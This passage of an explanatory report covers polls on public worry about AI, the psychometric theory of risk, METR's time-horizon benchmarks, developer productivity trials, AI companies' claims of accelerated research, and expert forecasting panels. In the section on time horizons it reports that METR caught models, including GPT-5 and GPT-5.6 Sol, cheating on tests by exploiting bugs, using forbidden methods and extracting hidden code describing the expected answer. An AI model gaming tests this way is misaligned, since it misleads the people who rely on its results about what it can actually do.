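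Only a quarter of the invited Swedes replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The results also do not transfer easily to the United States, where most adults expect someone to develop superhuman AI, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). That organisation campaigns for limits on AI, and it asked about superhuman AI in general, not only AI beyond human control.

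### Knowledge, use and worry

In some polls, people who say they know a lot about AI are more worried than others. In YouGov's late 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. Only about 133 people (12% of 1,110 respondents) were in this group, so its margin of error is more than eight points. But the overall figure implies that about 34% of the other respondents were concerned, and a 15-point gap is too large for sampling error to explain.

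Quinnipiac found something similar in March 2026, but its other questions complicate the result:

| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat excited | More good than harm in daily life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A great deal | 50% | 44% | 40% |
| A good amount | 39% | 44% | 40% |
| Just some | 35% | 37% | 33% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 12% | 22% |

People who claimed the most knowledge of AI were the most likely to be very concerned about it, but they were also far more excited than those who claimed hardly any. They seem to have stronger feelings in both directions. Some may just prefer emphatic answers, and so pick "a great deal" for knowledge and "very" for concern.

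Self-rated knowledge is also a poor measure of actual knowledge. Rutgers University's 2026 survey concluded that using AI raises people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. AI specialists, who presumably know a lot about AI, are much more positive than the public. Yam told 80,000 Hours that in Pew's comparison of the two groups, 76% of specialists expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. But most of these specialists work in AI, and people who expected it to do harm may have chosen another career.

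Frequent users of AI tend to be more positive about its overall effect. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly told YouGov that it would have a positive effect on society, about twice the share among all adults. Heavy users and non-users differ less on particular harms. Annenberg found that 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expected a negative impact on jobs, while 69% and 68% expected one on privacy. Workers who use AI in their jobs may be more worried about their job prospects than other workers. 80,000 Hours reports that Pew found 42% of them expected AI to mean fewer job opportunities for them, compared with 30% of other workers.

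These correlations cannot show that using AI or learning about it changes how worried people are. Worry may instead lead people to avoid AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that majorities of people who never use chatbots gave privacy and possible inaccuracy as reasons for not using them. People who are frightened by AI may also read more about it and end up knowing more.

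Income may also affect both AI use and worry. In Quinnipiac's poll, 62% of workers in households earning over $200,000 used AI in their jobs, compared with 11% in households earning under $50,000. The richer group was also twice as likely to expect AI to do more good than harm in daily life (52% against 26%). Well-paid people may have more useful things to do with AI and more savings if it goes badly, so they might be less worried even if they had never used it.

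Differences between age groups are easy to explain wrongly because polls can disagree about their direction. CBS News (2026) found in May that younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses, and suggested that familiarity with AI might be the reason. Two months earlier, Quinnipiac had found the reverse, with 81% of the youngest generation it polled and 57% of the oldest expecting fewer job opportunities. Familiarity can't explain both results, at least not in the same way.

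Changes in worry over time are also hard to explain by changes in knowledge. In Quinnipiac University's series, the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI went from 47% to 45%. Experiments are a better way to find out whether information changes worry.

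### The psychometric account of risk

In the 1970s, psychologists began to study why the public feared some technologies far more than specialists did. In their method, the psychometric approach, people rate many hazards on how risky they are and on qualities such as how new they are, whether people face them by choice, and how much control people have over them. Researchers then average the ratings for each hazard and look for qualities that tend to rise and fall together.

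*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) grouped most of these qualities into two factors. "Dread risk" combines dread with lack of control, potential for catastrophe, and an unfair split of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their harm. The public's ratings depended mostly on dread, while experts' ratings closely followed expected annual deaths. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, and experts ranked it twentieth. Later research by Slovic and others added distrust of the people who manage a hazard.

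If this account is right, people can be very worried about AI without finding it impressive, as long as they feel unable to control it and distrust those who do. That fits Gallup's results better than the simple explanation does, and it also fits what people say about control. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 61% wanted more, up from 55% a year earlier. Yam contrasts AI with smartphones, which people knowingly choose to buy. Some people in Britain evidently expect to use AI even though they would prefer to avoid it. King's College London (2026) found that 48% of people there would rather avoid AI-based technologies, but 43% expected to use them and only 26% disagreed that they would.

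Gottfried and colleagues report that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten are not confident that companies will develop and use it responsibly. Since 2024, lack of confidence in the government has risen 20 points among Democrats, to 74%, and fallen from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Democrats are also the party whose worry has grown. This fits the idea that distrust raises worry, but both changes could be reactions to a Republican president.

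The account fits the evidence on familiarity less well. If unfamiliar hazards seem riskier, worry should decline as people get used to AI. The share of Americans who have heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to about half in 2026, and the share who use ChatGPT more than doubled between 2023 and 2026. Yet Pew's measure of concern stayed at about its 2023 level. Adults under 30 use AI the most and have become more negative about it. Replying that AI keeps changing and so never becomes familiar would make the theory hard to disprove.

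Dread isn't obviously the main reason people worry either. Pew asked those who rated AI's risks as high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, from 27%, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy. Another 18% mentioned inaccurate information, and 17% mentioned loss of control. A gradual decline in people's ability to think for themselves is a serious worry, but quite unlike a nuclear accident. Yam was struck by how many answers mentioned the films *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But when Pew asked people in 2026 what technology first came to mind when they heard AI mentioned, about three in ten named chatbots and only about one in ten named robots or science fiction.

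The method is also limited because it averages everyone's ratings for each hazard. Those averages can help explain why nuclear power seems riskier than bicycles, but the same qualities may not explain why one person worries about AI more than another, or why worry jumped in 2023. Some qualities can also make a hazard more frightening while others make it less so, as Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* notes. Vaccines are man-made and compulsory, which makes them more frightening, but for some people other considerations outweigh this. Unless researchers measure how much each quality matters for AI, they can use the account to explain almost any poll result after the fact. They also need to measure perceived benefits, and *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* (Cole and Withey, 1981) suggested that researchers could adapt the same methods to do this.

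The public isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with experts. Slovic argued that ordinary people's idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that expert assessments usually leave out, such as whether those who bear a risk agreed to it. Experts on nuclear power or road safety also had estimates of annual deaths. No such record exists for the most extreme dangers from AI, so experts have to rely on judgement too.

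## Tests of AI systems: where progress has been fast, slow or disputed

AI progress continued in 2025, and AI systems have since become much better at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. They are still weaker at reading images, at tasks that call for judgement, and at getting easy questions right every time. It is much less clear how far the gains have made people and companies more productive.

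METR's time horizon has probably influenced this debate more than any other measurement. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly sharing the chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI's development, called the benchmark behind the chart the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. But the chart is easy to misread, partly because its main number depends heavily on the success rate METR chooses.

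### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can. The average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean, which very slow attempts distort less) becomes the task's length. Where nobody has produced a reliable time, METR uses an estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Software marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and staff review any that look like cheating.
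3. METR plots success against task length and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and here falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the time a person needs for a task, the curve gives the AI's chance of success as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%. For *p* to be 80%, (*t*/*h*)ᵇ has to equal 1/4.

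Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and *b* is 0.86. Its 80% horizon is then 16 × (1/4)^(1/0.86), or about 3.2 hours. That fivefold drop is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. Here are some other points on the same curve:

| Time a person needs | Chance that the system succeeds |
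| --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 31% |

An enthusiastic journalist could write that an AI system can now do two days' work, while a sceptical one could write that the same system fails at one in five three-hour jobs. A company that needs 99% success would care about how long a task the system can complete that reliably. That figure is five minutes, although METR has too few tasks to measure performance at that success rate properly.

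METR estimated that the Mythos preview had an 80% success rate on tasks that take human experts about three hours. The same day it published that figure, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A model may always succeed at some tasks near its 50% horizon and always fail at others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learns which tasks GPT-5 always gets right can therefore rely on it for those tasks more than the 50% figure suggests.

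### The latest horizons and their weak points

In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, meaning it could complete about half of the tasks that take people that long. They found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3 times a year.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year.

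Faisal gives no success rate for the working-week time horizon, though its length depends heavily on that rate. On the example curve, a horizon of 40 hours at a 50% success rate would be eight hours at 80%. If Faisal's figure is for 50%, as METR's best-known figures are, the horizon grew about seventeenfold in the 15 months after GPT-5's launch. This comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

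Long horizons are hard to measure because METR has few long tasks. The tasks behind the original figures mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, only 31 of which took eight hours or longer. The November update has longer tasks, but Faisal notes that the human completion times for them are mostly estimates.

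In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's older analysis, treating the human task times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves changed much more. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%.

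An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but does not change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

The horizon also counts every doubling in task length as an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that this is wrong for part of the range. Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of each length were for AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means some of the earlier growth was less impressive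 than it looked on the chart. The growth since early 2025 doesn't have this problem, because nearly all of it was above 30 minutes.

Cheating is a newer difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such attempts. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) had already described many cases of cheating by GPT-5. A model that cheats may be very capable, but an employer would have little use for a program that only appears to pass its tests.

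METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that software can score. They mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours, since an employee who already knows the project would be faster. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different levels. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole and not just by automatic tests. Code might pass every test and still not be good enough for any maintainer to accept.

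### Uneven results in late 2026

A model can be better at some things than others. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of capability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score, 166. It scores a record 170 for mathematics, but its 164 for software engineering is behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

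OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, up from 65.7% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That gain is fairly small, but the time per task fell from roughly 75 minutes to 40, which might matter more to someone waiting for the result.

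The test setup can affect a score more than the choice of model does. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with a different connection to the model, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI's announcement gave the higher figure. Both scores are real measurements, and they differ by much more than the scores of most competing models do.

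#### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts, in groups of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when scoring required consistent success across repeated tries and related questions.

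Part of that fall is arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right, and its errors are independent, it gets four in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower score therefore matters to a company that needs every answer in a series to be right, but it isn't evidence of a weakness that the higher score didn't show.

Weaker models did far worse. Across all 18 models, the share of question groups solved at least once exceeded the share solved consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues contrast these mistakes with AI's recent successes in mathematics, such as its part in computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

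At least one of five models had to fail each original prompt at least once in four tries, and reviewers kept only prompts where a failure would look absurd, so the questions are not a fair sample of easy questions. The results are good evidence that strong models still make elementary mistakes, but they probably overstate how often.

#### Judgement

Much of AI companies' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. This works well in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the method is harder to use for tasks where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction.

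METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI tests for its own research, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Narayanan's co-author Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has only a few such tasks, so it can't tell how quickly models are improving at them.

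### From test scores to daily work

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to find out whether AI made experienced programmers faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed.

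The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed it had saved them 20%. This is a good reason to be cautious about surveys in which people estimate how much time AI saves them.

METR's trial doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general. The developers already knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would, and they used the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a follow-up later that year and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

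These estimates are hard to trust, partly because both intervals include zero, but mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the follow-up may well underestimate the benefit. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but considered its data too weak to measure by how much.

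OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

If agents complete a little under half of tasks lasting two to four hours, the task length at which they succeed half the time on OpenAI's real work is probably a few hours at most. That is less than a tenth of the equivalent length reported for METR's tasks, which is a working week.

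Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is even larger at 80% success. He estimated the horizon for real research tasks at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models were 41 and 33 times as long. He also found that the gap had roughly tripled since June.

Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. This could greatly affect the 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of tasks of every length are impossible. A system would then have to succeed at about 94% of the rest (0.80/0.85) to reach 80% overall. In the worked example above, this would cut the 80% horizon from 3.2 hours to under 40 minutes, with no change in the system's ability.

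But a constant share of impossible tasks would not make the gap grow. It could grow if researchers gave agents harder tasks as the agents improved, or if AI were progressing more slowly on real work, as Naam believes. OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt his view. If success falls with task length as steeply as in the example, a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months implies that the horizon doubled about every four months, close to METR's rate. Naam's estimate covers a shorter period and a higher success rate, where small errors matter more. Real work seems to be much harder for AI than METR's tasks, but it is not yet clear that AI is improving more slowly at it.

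### AI companies' reports on their own speed

If AI makes AI research faster, progress could speed up a lot. The three leading American companies have given different accounts of whether this is happening.

Benchmark scores at Anthropic have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR calculated this from Anthropic's own capability index. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. A company can also make faster progress by hiring people or buying more computing power.

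Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, and METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment still deserves some weight because METR saw the evidence and was free to publish its main conclusions.

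Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

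The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account a few weeks later. According to The News International (2026), he said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains.

These accounts may be compatible. If each new advance is harder to find than the last, AI could be helping a great deal while only just keeping progress steady. The company's latest work may also have gone faster than the October report could show. For now, though, the October report is the better evidence, because it was based on measurements and a chief executive has commercial reasons to make his company's progress sound dramatic.

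At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter rose along with the use of coding agents and reached a record in August. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company's computing power also increased substantially, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the agents. More experiments don't necessarily produce more discoveries. High-level planning was still a small part of what the agents did.

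### The economic payoff

AI companies' revenue is the strongest evidence that AI is useful. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026), compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales projected over a full year, so it is not money already earned.

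Growing business spending on AI is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is mostly a toy. Businesses sometimes buy things that disappoint them, but if that view were right, they would be making the same mistake on a very large scale and still increasing their spending.

Revenue is still a poor measure of productivity, because customers may gain much more or much less than they pay. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is heavy use, but whether it was worth the money depends on how much more research the company did as a result, which can't be determined from its rising number of experiments. A test of paid work would help, but EconoTimes noted that same month that OpenAI had published no score for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of tasks from real occupations.

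The two sides in this dispute often rely on different evidence. Those who think the benefits are large can point to sales, while those who doubt it can point to Google DeepMind's steady progress despite AI-written code, and to trials in which the measured time savings are small or uncertain. Neither kind of evidence measures the effect on the whole economy.

### How past forecasts turned out

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people took part in a survey that asked what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results:

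| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
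| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some participants saw older starting scores of 55% for SWE-Bench Verified and 2% for FrontierMath, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The starting revenue figure was also out of date. Epoch AI estimated that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, so it grew almost fivefold in a year.

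These forecasters expected unusually fast AI progress. Half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, the results matched or beat their forecasts on four of the five benchmarks, and fell short only on SWE-Bench Verified. If AI had stalled in 2025, their forecasts should have been far too high.

The people who correctly predicted how fast AI would improve overestimated how much the public would respond, at least as measured by the share of Americans who saw technology as the country's biggest problem. They expected that share to rise roughly fivefold, but it rose only slightly. Some of them had thought that job losses and safety worries would move AI up the public's list of problems.

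Accurate forecasts for one year are weak evidence that the same people's longer-term forecasts are right. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later, so the 2025 results don't show which group is right about when such machines will arrive.

Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expects faster progress than most people do, but he had himself predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

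Epoch AI and Todd reached different conclusions partly because they scored different people. Epoch AI's participants were mostly readers of an AI newsletter, while Todd's comparison included the public and professional forecasters with no special interest in AI. It also covered most of 2026, when even well-informed people underestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, describes forecasts for 2026 made on 14 January that year. Within weeks, those about software engineering seemed much too conservative.

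### Which doubts have held up

The claim that AI had generally stopped improving was wrong, and no plausible error in METR's measurements would change that. Even if METR's latest time horizon were 2.3 times too long, a possibility ErnestScribbler considered, horizons would still have grown about sevenfold since GPT-5. AI results in mathematics and cybersecurity also improved, and revenue grew. None of this evidence depends on METR's method.

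The claim that AI progress had stopped was less obviously wrong in August 2025. Someone who used GPT-5 for everyday questions may have seen little improvement because earlier models already answered most of those questions well. Harder tasks had more room for improvement, but few people attempt them. It was a mistake to conclude from everyday use that progress had stopped everywhere.

Doubts about reliability have held up much better. eWeek reports that over six months at OpenAI, more than half of the *successful* agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI has more experience with these systems than almost anyone, so other employers probably can't leave long tasks to AI either. Reliability is improving, though, and doubters who treat unreliability as a permanent limit have no good evidence that it is.

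It is no longer reasonable to say that few customers will pay for AI, but it is still reasonable to doubt that it has made most of them much more productive. Doubts about AI's judgement are the hardest to assess. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review, in remarks that Faisal quotes, that tasks requiring judgement are much harder to study and especially to quantify. A model could become considerably better at choosing research directions before anyone had a test that could detect it.

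## Expert surveys and forecasting panels: expecting fast progress and being worried are different things

AI specialists generally expect faster progress than the public does, but they are more hopeful about the results. If expecting fast progress were the main reason for worry, specialists would be more worried than the public. Yet some of the specialists who expect the fastest progress are also among the most frightened, so knowing a lot about AI doesn't necessarily make people relaxed about it.

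### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The best evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. It asks the same people for numerical forecasts every month, so it can track how their views change. Its 339 experts include much-cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). These groups gave similar forecasts, and people in the industry were not noticeably more bullish than economists.

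The institute puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, so they may not know much about AI. Many people in the public group had taken part in earlier research and were unusually engaged. The institute weights the public group's answers to match the American population.

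In the first three waves, the experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. The median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10%. The median forecasts for the FrontierMath benchmark in 2030 were 75% among experts and 50% among the public, and AI models had passed both by September 2026.

One often-quoted result from those waves was wrong. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The forum writer titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose it should answer 23%, even if she saw no chance of a majority doing so. The institute corrected the wording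 in its announcement but maintained that the mistake did not affect its main findings.

#### What changed in nine months

In its first wave, in the summer of 2025, LEAP asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. It used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a "technology of the decade" (level 7), electricity is a "technology of the century" (8) and agriculture is a "technology of the millennium" (9). The Forecasting Research Institute asked again in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, and compared the answers of people who had taken part both times:

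| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Average expected level, spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Specialists expected more from AI in the second of these two waves than in the first, even though talk of a slowdown had spread in between. The change was modest, with about three quarters of participants moving by no more than one level and 11% lowering their forecast by more than that. The scale measures only the size of AI's impact, so a technology that ruined the world would score at least as highly as one that cured every disease.

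In the eighth wave, panelists also answered indirect questions about AGI. They gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this, assuming it happens. The definition was the one described earlier, which requires AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive and, assuming it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. An expert who gave both answers would see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, the expert's overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive, with a median year of 2047.

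There is also some doubt about what standard the panelists had in mind for these dates. A footnote to the institute's summary defines AGI as a system that outperforms the *top* human at the vast majority of non-physical work, which is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.

#### Speed, benefit and disaster

In LEAP's eighth wave, the institute asked when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and whether AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive. In the ninth wave, in May and June, it asked for the chance that AI would cause a major harm event by 2050, meaning one that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage.

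| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median year for reliable eight-hour software tasks | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the country | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| Median chance of a major harm event by 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |

Superforecasters expected the fastest progress and were the most likely to expect a positive effect, while the public was lowest on both measures. So the public's pessimism does not come from a belief that AI is advancing especially fast.

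The public thought a major harm event much less likely than the other groups did, so its worry does not come from expecting more disasters either. A person can consistently expect a technology to cause disasters and still think it is good overall. Most people think this about cars, which kill more than a million people a year.

Some of the public's pessimism seems to come from worry that AI may weaken people's thinking. Among the public, 39% expected AI to make people worse at making difficult decisions and 36.9% expected it to make them better, while 58.3% of experts expected an improvement. On problem-solving, 72.7% of experts expected an improvement, compared with 48.6% of the public. This fits the answers to Pew's open-ended question, in which people who rated AI's risks as high most often cited the erosion of human abilities. But about two thirds of both experts and the public expected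 people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships.

The three groups in LEAP's comparison differ in education, income and much else, any of which could affect how hopeful they are. Members of the public who don't expect a positive effect may expect a neutral one, so we can't count them all as worried. We also can't infer from differences between the groups whether, within each group, people who expect fast progress worry more.

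### How the choice of experts affects the result

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that 56% of experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Only 15% of experts were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51% of the public. Experts were also less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (39% against 64%).

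Pew defined an expert as someone who had written or presented work at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, lived in the United States, and confirmed that their work related to AI. It emailed the people it could find, and 1,013 responded between August and October 2024. The conferences covered ethics and policy as well as technical research, so the sample was not limited to people who build AI. Pew weights its surveys of the public to match the population, but it could not do the same for AI experts because nobody knows exactly who makes up that group.

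Among the experts, 63% of men expected a positive effect, compared with 36% of women. The overall figure of 56% implies that about 74% of the respondents were men (0.74 × 63 + 0.26 × 36 ≈ 56). With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%. That is still almost three times the public's figure, so the mix of men and women explains only a small part of the gap between experts and the public.

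More of the gap probably exists because, as mentioned earlier, people who fear AI tend to choose other careers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Experts may also be more hopeful because they know more, or because they earn well from AI. Pew's survey can't separate these explanations.

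Pew's experts were about as worried as the public about several dangers. Among experts, 70% were highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Similar shares of both groups wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. The groups differed much more on job losses, which highly concerned 56% of the public but only 25% of experts. Experts who can easily find other work may have less reason to worry.

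Pew and LEAP asked about AI's effect on the country over the same length of time. Their experts gave almost the same answer (56% for Pew and 57.5% for LEAP), but their public groups gave very different ones (17% and 42%). The passage of time is unlikely to explain this gap, since Pew's measure of concern barely changed between 2024 and 2026. Pew offered "equally positive and negative" and "not sure" as answers, which may have drawn many people away from "positive". LEAP's unusually engaged public may also be more hopeful than ordinary Americans. If so, LEAP understates how much more hopeful experts are than the public.

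### Economists expect capable AI and modest change

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in March 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists to forecast AI's progress and its economic effects separately. They also surveyed AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public.

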